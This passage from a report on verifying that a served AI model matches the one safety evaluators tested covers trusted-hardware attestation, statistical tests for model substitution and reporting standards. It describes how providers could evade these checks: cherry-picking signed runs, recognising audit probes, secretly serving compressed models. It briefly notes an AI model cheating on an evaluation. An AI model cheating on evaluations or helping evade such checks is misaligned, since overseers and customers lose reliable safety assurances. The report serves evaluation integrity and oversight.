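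Chantasantitam and colleagues removed most of that penalty in 2026 by extending the protected area to an NVIDIA H100 graphics card. The card generates a report of its state, which the program includes in what it signs. Llama 3.1, this time uncompressed, took 7.93 minutes to complete a broad multiple-choice test with hashing and signing, and 7.73 minutes without them.

That figure applies when the whole test set fits in protected memory. If it stays on an ordinary disk, a dishonest operator could change a question after the program has hashed the file but before the model reads it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the program reads it. They combine each record dᵢ with its position i and multiply the hashes together modulo a very large prime:

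M = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the records in random order. A changed or misplaced record still alters the product. This took about 2.3 milliseconds per record, or roughly a minute over the whole test.

A single answer again took much longer, 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the program had to hash about 15 gigabytes of weights first. The program hashed the weights only once for a series of fifty questions, which took 256 seconds instead of 227.

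These percentages somewhat understate the technique's total overhead. Laminator and PAL\*M compare a protected machine that signs results with a protected machine that doesn't, so they leave out the overhead of protection itself. A buyer deciding whether to move from ordinary servers would need to know the overhead of both protection and signing.

Model size is still an obstacle. PAL\*M assumes that the weights fit on one card, and the card it used had 94 gigabytes of memory. Model X, at 2 terabytes, would need at least 22 such cards, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's protected mode did not support using several cards together. Google's pilot with OpenMined showed that outsiders can test a closed commercial model in protected hardware, but it used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

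Mathematical proofs have lagged behind the hardware route for large models. In April 2026 Bicakci considered them too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights, and expected them to become an alternative only in the medium to long term. FlashProve, the Anthropic prototype that Pogorelec reported on, may be a later exception. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. It proves which weights produced a single answer, but an evaluation may involve thousands of long answers, so whether anyone uses it to certify a test will depend on how much computation each proof takes.

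### How a valid signature can mislead

Every check can pass on the wrong model. The program signs the hash of whatever weights it receives, and the verifier compares that hash with whatever the manifest lists. If the manifest lists a checkpoint saved a month before launch, a report on that checkpoint passes. A customer who sees only the word "verified" therefore can't tell whether the model it uses is the one that was evaluated. To find out, the hospital group has to compare the hash that comes with its answers to the one in the evaluator's attestation.

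A signature also doesn't cover parts that nobody measured. Ristea and Mavroudis count misuse classifiers, retrieval components and routing among the parts of a configuration that can change what an evaluator sees. None of the designs in the table above has a separate entry for a classifier or a router. If the weights of Model X ran in a protected area and its biology classifier ran on an ordinary server, the developer could raise the classifier's threshold until it blocked almost nothing. Every answer would still come with a valid signature for h.

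An unmeasured classifier does little harm to a claim about what knowledge the weights contain. But a claim that users can't get dangerous answers depends on the classifier, so the measurement has to include the classifier's weights and threshold. An unmeasured router is less of a problem. If it sends a request to a different model, the answer comes back with a different hash or no signature, and a customer who checks will notice.

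The processor hashes the program when it starts. If the program later loads a new system prompt or an adapter, that measurement stays the same, so nobody will see the change unless the program also hashes the new file and signs the hash.

Agents are harder to measure because much of what they do depends on tools. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a prototype, addresses this by tying the hash of the weights to a list of the tool calls and system access that a task should need. A monitor in the protected area checks each action against the list, blocks any that isn't on it, and signs a record of the action and the decision. Signing added less than 1% to running time. One of the monitor's checks relies on another language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law. The signature shows that this model approved the action, but the action may still be unlawful.

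#### Repeated runs

A signed score comes from one run, so a developer with its own protected hardware could run the test ten times and publish the result it likes best, with a genuine signature. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, as in the earlier 60-question example, the lowest of ten would on average be about 9 points too low. The evaluator can prevent this selection by issuing one nonce for each permitted run and treating a missing result as suspicious.

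Someone who honestly repeats the test may also get a different score. Sokolov points out that a signature ties a particular output to a particular state of the machine, but doesn't show that the same machine would produce that output again. Exact repetition would require identical arithmetic and a record of the random number generator's state, so a different score from a second evaluator doesn't prove that the first signature was false.

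#### Results without transcripts

Releasing only one overall result protects the weights and the questions, but it also prevents the evaluator from reading the transcripts of what the model did. METR, for example, would have been unlikely to find GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from a single score. An evaluator could have a second model grade the transcripts inside the protected area, but nobody could supervise that grader. The evaluator could instead negotiate the release of some transcripts, but this would give up part of the secrecy that made the arrangement acceptable to the developer.

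### Who the reader has to trust instead

With trusted hardware, readers have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. The chip maker, or anyone who obtains its signing keys, could produce a valid-looking report on a test that never happened. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both supplied the protected hardware and ran the data centre, two roles that readers might prefer to separate.

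Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which report to believe. This makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of three makers independently has a 5% chance of having compromised hardware, the chance that all three reports are unreliable is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one machine exposes the weights or the questions is about 14%. That trade-off would suit a public test on an open-weight model, but it looks much worse for a secret biology test on a closed model.

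Whoever writes the manifest has just as much power, because a report is only as reliable as the manifest it is compared with. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the organisation under scrutiny keeps its own manifest, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to hold it. For Model X, the evaluator could write the entries for the test and the developer could write the entries for the model. A third party would then have to confirm that the developer's entries describe the released product.

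#### Physical attacks

The arrangement is secure only if nobody can tamper with the chip, and people have done so. Duddu and colleagues accept that a leaked signing key would undermine Laminator's results, and cite a 2018 attack that extracted such keys from the Intel technology they used. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others that make two memory addresses refer to the same location.

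The designs differ in whether they claim to resist physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues include attackers with physical access in their threat model and rely on encrypted memory to stop them. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude these attackers, such as anyone who inserts a device between the processor and its memory or swaps the graphics card. KNOX also excludes physical attacks.

This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server and worries about other customers. It is much harder to accept for safety evaluations, where the party with a reason to cheat may own the data centre. Few developers would probably risk their reputation by attacking their own processors, and doing so takes specialist skill, but the guarantee is still weakest against the developers it is meant to constrain. The parties could put the machines in a data centre that the developer doesn't control,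 if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

Chip makers can repair some flaws. The measurement covers the chip's low-level software, so a verifier can refuse reports from versions with a known weakness. A report signed before anyone knew about the weakness is harder to judge, because a forgery from that period could look exactly like a genuine one.

### What AI providers offer

Providers have adopted very little of this for evaluations. *BEYOND TRAINING* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 review of twenty technical means of governing AI systems in use, found that Amazon, OpenAI and Google offered customers a service for evaluating models. None of them cryptographically signs the results, so anyone could have edited a result that a customer forwards to a regulator. The finding covers services for customers and doesn't show what the companies do in their own safety tests. OpenAI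 had scheduled its service to close on November 30.

| Technique | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Reports of evaluation results, unsigned | Available now |
| Running a model in a protected area and proving it | Two to three years |
| Cryptographically signed evaluation results | Five to ten years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Five to ten years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Five to ten years |

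Ansari's estimates for signed results and certificates cover what is missing from commercial products. They look too pessimistic beside PAL\*M, which already signs both test results and answers on hardware that anyone can buy, but PAL\*M is a laboratory prototype for a model with 8 billion weights, far from a service with millions of users. Ansari also finds no technique adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

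Anthropic and Google already sign blocks of their models' reasoning so that their servers can check that it is genuine when a customer's software sends it back. An outsider can't tell from these signatures which weights were running.

Google also rents out protected machines, but according to Ansari it doesn't offer customers of its Gemini interface a way to confirm that their requests run on one. Ansari attributes the lack of such services to companies' product choices, not to missing technology, and thinks providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

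## Testing from outside whether a served model is the one evaluated

An evaluator who can't get proof from the provider has to judge a released model by its answers. While testing Model X before launch, the evaluator can send it a set of harmless prompts many times and store the answers. Three months later, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public service with the same settings and compares the two sets of answers.

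Even an unchanged model will answer differently the second time, so the evaluator asks whether both sets could plausibly have come from one distribution, meaning the same probability for every possible answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one of them

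P is the probability that the reference gives answer y, and Q is the probability that the service does. The evaluator can run a copy of the published weights as the reference for an open-weight model, but has to use the stored answers for a closed model such as Model X.

### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator asks Model X to name a colour, in one word, 20 times before launch and 20 times afterwards. Before launch it answers "blue" 14 times and "green" 6 times. Afterwards it answers "blue" 6 times and "green" 14 times.

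1. Among all pairs of answers from before launch, 55.8% match.
2. Among all pairs from after launch, 55.8% match.
3. Among pairs with one answer from each date, 42% match.
4. The statistic is 0.558 + 0.558 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.276.

If the model hadn't changed, answers from different dates would match about as often as answers from the same date, and the statistic would be close to zero. To see how often chance alone gives 0.276 or more, the evaluator randomly splits all 40 answers into two groups of 20, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. About 2.6% of the splits reach 0.276. This share is the p-value. It is below the usual limit of 5%, so the evaluator rejects H₀.

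If the evaluator had only ten answers from each date, in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 18%, and the evaluator couldn't reject H₀. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that the model is the same, especially in a small test.

### The main tests

Gao and colleagues use the same statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, on longer answers. They ask a model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens, and measure agreement between two continuations by counting the positions where their tokens match. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% against a range of changes.

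In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

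A provider can easily notice the same prompt sent ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary-looking prompts once each. For each prompt, they generate 100 answers from their own copy of the model and score every answer by how improbable its words are under that copy. If the service's answer scores above 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the two models are the same, and tend to bunch if they differ. The method needs the reference weights, so an outside evaluator couldn't use it on Model X.

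*LLMmap* (2024) instead identifies a model from a list of known ones. It sends questions chosen to bring out differences between models, and a trained classifier matches the answers to a version. Ristea and Mavroudis give its accuracy as over 95% among 42 versions, using eight questions. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

### A different model, altered weights or lower precision

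A claim about a service can concern the model's family, its exact version, the endpoint, or the route a request takes. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that evidence for one doesn't prove the others. For a safety claim, the evaluator mostly wants to know whether the service runs a different model, altered weights, or the same weights at lower precision. Outside tests are good at detecting a different model, less dependable for altered weights, and often poor at detecting lower precision.

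Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and could tell every pair apart in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family, where statistical power fell to about 75%. LLMmap also distinguishes models well, but its designers wanted it to ignore small changes. It could confirm that the hospital group is still using some version of Model X without detecting that an update had weakened the refusals.

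Training a model on one subject can detectably change its outputs on others. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a small set of programming examples, their Wikipedia test could detect the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. An evaluator with a secret biology test may therefore be able to detect changed weights using harmless prompts on other subjects.

The results for lower-precision models depend on how much the provider compresses the weights. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some share of requests to a substitute, and averaged their test's power over shares from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

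| What the provider secretly serves | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit version | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| An 8-bit version | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| The model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.89 | Not tested | 0.89–0.90 |

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had similar difficulty detecting 8-bit versions. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

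Results differ on how well the maximum mean discrepancy detects 8-bit versions. Gao and colleagues found it strong, but Cai and colleagues measured a power below 20% on smaller models. Larger samples probably help. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 800 short requests for each check and detected a switch to 8-bit weights at the next check.

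Answers to ordinary questions alone can't show whether a safety score still holds after compression, because the compressed model may differ from the original only on dangerous questions.

### Monitoring a service with one-word answers

Running the Gao test every hour would cost about $146 a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce this to 14 cents. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and read the log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible tokens. These numbers wobble between identical requests, so the method averages them over a number of requests:

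S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the stored sample, b̄ᵢ is its average in the new sample, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling gives a p-value, as in the colour example. In controlled experiments the method could detect a single step of further training, but LoRA adapters were much harder to detect because they change the weights less.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, so nobody outside the providers knows what those changes were.

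None of the 37 was at OpenAI. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was among the OpenAI endpoints that appeared unchanged, although the same model name returned 129 system fingerprints in two months of 2026. The two studies cover different periods, and this one counted only large shifts. Still, the contrast suggests that many changes in OpenAI's fingerprint have little effect on the model's output.

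In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, they propose a method that needs only the output text. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, the unchanged model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same word every time.

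The method runs each of five such prompts three times. If both words are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same word all three times on any one prompt, but only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so on all five.

The border inputs revealed lasting changes at eight of the 53 endpoints monitored over 23 days. One change has a public explanation in Together AI's changelog, which shows that the company had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

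Border inputs are specific to a model, so the evaluator of Model X would have to find them during pre-release access. The search failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first word the model generates. This may seriously limit the method for the most capable models, since their developers often hide the reasoning.

### False alarms from harmless changes

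All these methods respond to changes in output, whatever the cause. In December 2025, the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on another host, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm, while the developer's own service showed no change.

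A single missing space can distort a test's result. Zhu and colleagues found that a maximum mean discrepancy test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Exact comparison is even more sensitive to small differences. Cai and colleagues asked several services for each model's most likely answer to 100 prompts, and the text never exactly matched the output of their own copies.

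Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An evaluator who tests an unchanged Model X every day for 90 days, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over successive checks before declaring a change.

Collecting more data can increase false accusations, because a larger sample also detects smaller harmless differences. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CertClaim*, using services that let an AI agent write code. They honestly served an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that a provider might reasonably choose, such as with reasoning switched off or a system prompt added. Three of the six existing tests they tried rejected every service with reasoning switched off. When they used their own measurements of agent behaviour and compared services only to the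 default configuration, collecting four times as much data raised the average rate of false accusations across six settings from 23.7% to 37.0%.

The proposed remedy is to list the permitted configurations in advance and reject the provider's claim only if none of them explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the rate of false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%.

But Lu and colleagues want to know whether customers get the model they pay for, so they treat a new system prompt as harmless. A safety evaluator would choose the permitted configurations differently. If it permitted only those it had tested, an alarm about any other configuration would be correct.

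In the same experiments, some of the permitted changes altered the agent's behaviour more than removing the model's refusals did. Ordinary programming tasks rarely give a model anything to refuse, so an evaluator who used only such tasks could flag a new system prompt but miss the removal of refusals.

Published error rates may not include cases where a test rejects an honest provider because it changed its settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, counts a false positive only when the service runs the claimed model in the reference configuration.

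*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) recommends collecting the reference answers in the same minute and configuration as the answers under test, which would remove much of this noise. The evaluator of Model X can't do that with answers it stored three months earlier. The developer could keep the tested system running privately so that the evaluator could query it and the served model at the same time, but the evaluator would have to trust that the private copy hadn't changed.

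An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that organisations using a provider's model audit it again after a changed fingerprint, a redirect or a notice that a version will be withdrawn. For Model X, that would mean repeating the secret test, or at least asking the developer what had changed.

### Providers who recognise the test

Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that, unlike those discussed so far, tries to deceive the verifier. It changes a model and tunes the new version to give the old answers to the prompts, called probes, that it expects the verifier to use. Even unlimited queries don't help if the provider has prepared for all of them.

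A provider could also cheat without retraining anything. It could recognise well-known probes and send them to the original model while sending other requests to the cheaper one, or it could replace only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit version supplied one answer in five, the maximum mean discrepancy test detected the substitution no better than chance. They conclude that no software-only method can reliably catch a determined provider. Log probabilities are the strongest evidence of this kind, but a provider can stop returning them.

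Ristea and Mavroudis propose dividing the probes into two sets. The evaluator publishes one set so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeps the other private, changing it over time. The evaluator can then detect whether the provider has adapted to the public probes, because results on those probes will stay the same while results on the private ones shift.

An experiment in *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by the tools they choose, supports this idea. A substitute model that had adapted to a set of probes passed on those probes but failed on new ones. If a provider recognises the probes and can reproduce the original model's choices on them exactly, the substitution is undetectable on those probes.

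Private probes are harder to maintain for a closed model than they might seem from the proposal. Every probe needs a baseline from the tested system, and the evaluator can collect baselines only while it has access to that system. The provider also sees each probe when the evaluator uses it, after which it is no longer safely private. To check Model X with 20 new probes a month for a year, at ten answers each, the evaluator would need to store 2,400 answers before launch. It could publish a salted commitment to the probes and answers then, to prove later that it hadn't chosen them to make the developer look bad.

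The probes also have to look like normal traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use. Zhu and colleagues use single ordinary prompts, which would be harder to spot than repeated ones. Even so, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend probing mainly for detecting unintended drift, and hardware proof where a regulator needs certainty about a provider that has a reason to cheat.

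### When the tested variant should differ from the public one

All these comparisons assume that the public service should behave like the system the evaluator tested. That assumption fails if the evaluator tested a helpful-only variant. The public Model X should refuse dangerous requests that the variant answered, so the two should differ even if the developer is honest. A match on those requests would give the hospital group more reason to worry, because it would mean the public model no longer refuses them.

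Restricting the probes to harmless subjects doesn't fully solve this. Removing refusals usually involves further training, and the programming experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that training on one subject can change answers on another. A sensitive test might therefore reject the public model even if the developer had done everything it promised. A test that ignores small changes, such as LLMmap, might accept it, but could also accept a later version with new abilities.

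The evaluator can avoid part of the problem by also collecting baseline answers from the launch candidate with its production safeguards on. Comparing those answers with the public service's later answers would be a fair test of whether the released system is still the launch candidate, but it wouldn't show that the helpful-only variant and the launch candidate came from the same checkpoint.

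## What an attestation should state about the system tested

An evaluator who compares the public Model X with stored answers needs to know which variant produced those answers and which safeguards were on at the time. The hospital group needs the same facts to judge whether the score applies to the service it is buying. Somebody at the developer or the evaluator knew nearly all of these facts on the day of the test and could have recorded them with little effort. Current standards and laws mostly require less than the hospital group would need.

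### What existing standards and laws require

The most exact rule is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets a minimum for each item and a higher bar for "full credit". At minimum, a developer must state "which instances of a model were used in evaluations", whether any was identical to the deployed version, and whether each had its full safeguards. A developer that tested only an earlier or alternative version gets full credit if it also gives "some estimate of its capability difference" from the deployed model.

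A brief description in words is enough for that estimate. OpenAI's two sentences about incremental improvements to o1 would probably have earned full credit.

STREAM's sample wording shows how easily an identifier can be ambiguous. It distinguishes two versions of an invented model by timestamps accurate to the second. One checkpoint is dated 1/11/2024, which could mean January 11 or November 1, because the other checkpoint's date (15/12/2024) puts the day first and the release date (1/20/2025) puts the month first. A hash would remove the ambiguity, but STREAM's rule on model versions doesn't call for one.

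*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three reports fully described how the company had drawn out the model's abilities.

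An attestation should also identify the version of the test, because the format can affect how models compare. In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, in a format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reporting elsewhere is worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected over 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these details, while the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

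Reuel and colleagues also had to match up different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Treating these as one model makes results easier to find, but "gpt-4" is an alias and "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot, so they may not always have referred to the same weights.

Outside evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped write it, applies it by testing snapshots "as close to their deployment configuration as possible", and also reports its scaffolds, settings and dates of access. SecureBio therefore commits to seeking a realistic snapshot, but not to measuring how much it differs from the released model.

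In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide recommends that evaluators record "the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings" and document whether safeguards were on. The commit hash identifies the exact version of the evaluator's own test code, not the model, so an evaluator could follow the guide and still identify the model only by a version name.

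The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency, and refers evaluators to it for more detail on settings. NIST intends the draft's practices for voluntary use and invited comments until March 31, 2026, in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines a configuration as the exact system and test conditions, "beyond the model name". OpenAI wants reports to cover the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". That list doesn't mention the checkpoint. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks for the version and settings so that others can repeat the evaluation or relate it to their own use.

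The two main legal texts are less specific about the tested system. Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report describing the model versions they offer or plan to offer, including how the versions differ in safeguards and risks. Signatories must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. The chapter doesn't explicitly require them to tie each score to a checkpoint.

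California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to say which checkpoint they or the evaluators assessed.

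| Text | How the developer or evaluator identifies the system | Safeguard state | Comparison with the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Version and settings | Yes | Whether identical, plus an estimate of any difference for full credit |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Configuration, settings and dates of access | Yes | No, but the snapshot should be close |
| International Network's guide | Version, provider and settings | Yes | No |
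| OpenAI's playbook | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and budget | Yes | Only in general terms |
| ISED's advice | Version and settings | Not specifically | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Versions offered or planned | Yes | Not explicitly |
| SB 53 | Model and release date | No | No |

None of these requires a hash of the weights or a commitment to them, so an evaluator could follow every row and the hospital group still could not tell whether the weights had changed since the test.

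### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Certifiers of security products have faced a similar problem for decades. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying products such as operating systems and smart cards. The vendor first writes a document that defines the "target of evaluation", listing the product's version and the parts the certificate will and won't cover. A laboratory tests that target, and a government-approved body certifies the product "in its evaluated configuration". The vendor also supplies instructions for setting up the product in that configuration.

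A customer who switches on an excluded feature is no longer using the certified configuration. The evaluated configuration can also be one that few people want. In 1995, under an earlier American scheme, Windows NT 3.5 earned a security rating for use without a network connection. The rating was accurate, but an office that networked its computers couldn't rely on it.

When a vendor changes a certified product, it can send the certification body an analysis of the change. The body then decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new evaluation. For hosted AI models, the company that made the change normally decides whether it matters.

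FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage keys. Each public certificate lists the module's exact versions and the operating environments in which a laboratory tested it. The certificate can also include a caveat, for example that the validation applies only when the module runs in its approved mode. A software module has to check its own integrity when it starts, so a damaged or altered copy should not run.

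Under the standard, a vendor may also declare that a validated module still works in an environment the laboratory didn't test, but the validation programme gives no assurance about how the module performs there. Readers can therefore distinguish what the laboratory tested from what the vendor only claims.

Several of these practices would work for AI attestations:

- The certificate names an exact version and configuration.
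- Caveats appear on the certificate itself.
- Someone other than the vendor judges whether a change matters.
- The certifier distinguishes tested environments from untested ones.

However, the schemes depend on the customer having the product. A bank that buys a certified firewall can check the version, follow the setup instructions and refuse an update. The hospital group can't do any of this with Model X, because the developer controls the configuration. For a hosted model, the "evaluated configuration" is therefore mostly the provider's promise about its own future behaviour.

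The other difficulty is that AI models can change faster than a certification programme can validate them. A FIPS 140 validation often takes many months, while OpenAI replaced the model behind "chat-latest" about every six weeks in 2026. Tying a certificate to an exact version causes a problem even for products that change more slowly. When a vendor repairs a security hole, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the programme has processed the change. US agencies have sometimes had to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

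The same rule, under which any change cancels the whole attestation, would be harmful for AI safeguards. When SecureBio reported weak refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a safer variant a week later. The rule would have given OpenAI a reason to delay that improvement. It would be better for each result to lapse only when a component it depends on changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops holding. They would combine occasional deep reviews with new reviews after major changes, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts of a service.

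### A full statement for Model X

The hypothetical statement below replaces the single sentence that the evaluator of Model X originally signed. As before, the evaluator accessed the model through the developer's servers and never had a copy of the weights.

| Item | What the statement records | How the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Internal checkpoint "mx-rc3", saved on February 24 at 09:15 UTC; planned public name "Model X" | The developer said so |
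| Weights | A salted commitment to the hash of the served weights and tokenizer, with a separate one for the image encoder; the developer computed the hashes | The developer said so, and supplied the commitments before the test |
| Precision and host | 16-bit weights on the developer's own servers | The developer said so |
| Variant | Launch candidate with trained refusals; no adapter | The developer said so |
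| System-level safeguards | Biology classifiers off, other filters on | The developer said so; the evaluator saw no blocked answers |
| System prompt | One hidden instruction, described in a sealed record | The developer said so |
| Scaffold and tools | The evaluator's own test software, with its Git commit hash; no tools | The evaluator verified it |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, temperature 1, at most 32,000 tokens per answer, one attempt per question in each run | The evaluator verified what it requested; the developer said its servers applied it |
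| Test | Version 4 of a secret biology test with 60 questions, in three full runs | The evaluator verified it |
| Result | 74 of 180 answers correct, or 41.1%; 3 refusals; danger threshold 60% | The evaluator verified it |
| Dates | Access from March 3 to March 10; runs on March 4, 6 and 9 | The evaluator verified it |
| Released model | On launch day, March 31: same weights, tokenizer, image encoder and precision; biology classifiers on; new system prompt | The developer said so |
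| When the result lapses | The developer changes the weights, tokenizer, image encoder or precision, or gives the model new tools | The evaluator chose the conditions |

The public summary could still be short: "A launch candidate of Model X, with its biology classifiers off, scored 41% on our secret test, below the danger threshold of 60%. The developer states that it released the same weights on March 31." The hospital group can then see who vouches for each part.

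The evaluator can't complete the entry on the released model when the test ends, because on March 10 no released model exists. The statement therefore needs two dated signatures. The evaluator signs the test results in March, and the developer signs the released-model entry on launch day. OpenAI didn't name the two o1 checkpoints until two weeks after launch, and a blank entry on launch day would have made the omission obvious.

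The right-hand column matters because the evaluator can vouch for the test and the score, but everything that identifies the weights comes from the developer. The evaluator of Model X has no assurance that the developer's information is accurate, although *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists such an assurance among the things the two sides may need.

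Brundage and colleagues would express this distinction using four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. The Model X statement belongs near the bottom because its most important entries rest on the developer's word.

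Some seemingly minor entries affect how a reader should interpret the score. Because of the three refusals, the true figure is between 41.1% and 42.8%. The token limit can matter much more. OpenAI's playbook cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

The evaluator writes the conditions under which the attestation lapses, because only the evaluator knows the test questions. Some questions include photographs, so the evaluator lists a change to the image encoder as one of the conditions. This warns the developer and the hospital group without showing them any questions, although both may guess that the test uses images.

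### Four changes to Model X

#### A later checkpoint ships

If the developer trains the model for another three weeks and releases checkpoint "mx-rc5", the launch-day entry has to read "different weights", so the hospital group knows that the score is for an earlier version.

The score may still be useful. With the refusals counted as correct, it was about 17 points below the threshold, so the old conclusion still holds if the extra training and any ability the test failed to draw out add less than that in total. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running both versions on a benchmark that isn't too easy for them. If mx-rc5 gained two points on a comparable public biology test, the hospital group could reasonably keep relying on the result, but if it gained twelve, the evaluator should repeat the secret test.

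#### The developer retunes a classifier

In May the developer raises the threshold of the biology classifier because it was blocking too many harmless questions. The score remains valid because the evaluator tested the model with that classifier off, and none of the listed conditions for the attestation to lapse has been met.

The hospital group may be more interested in whether its staff could get dangerous answers, but the statement never supported a claim about that. If the evaluator had also measured the refusal rate of the full production service, the classifier's version and threshold would have been conditions of that second result. The refusal result would then have stopped applying after the change in May, while the capability score would still have applied.

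#### The evaluator tested a helpful-only variant

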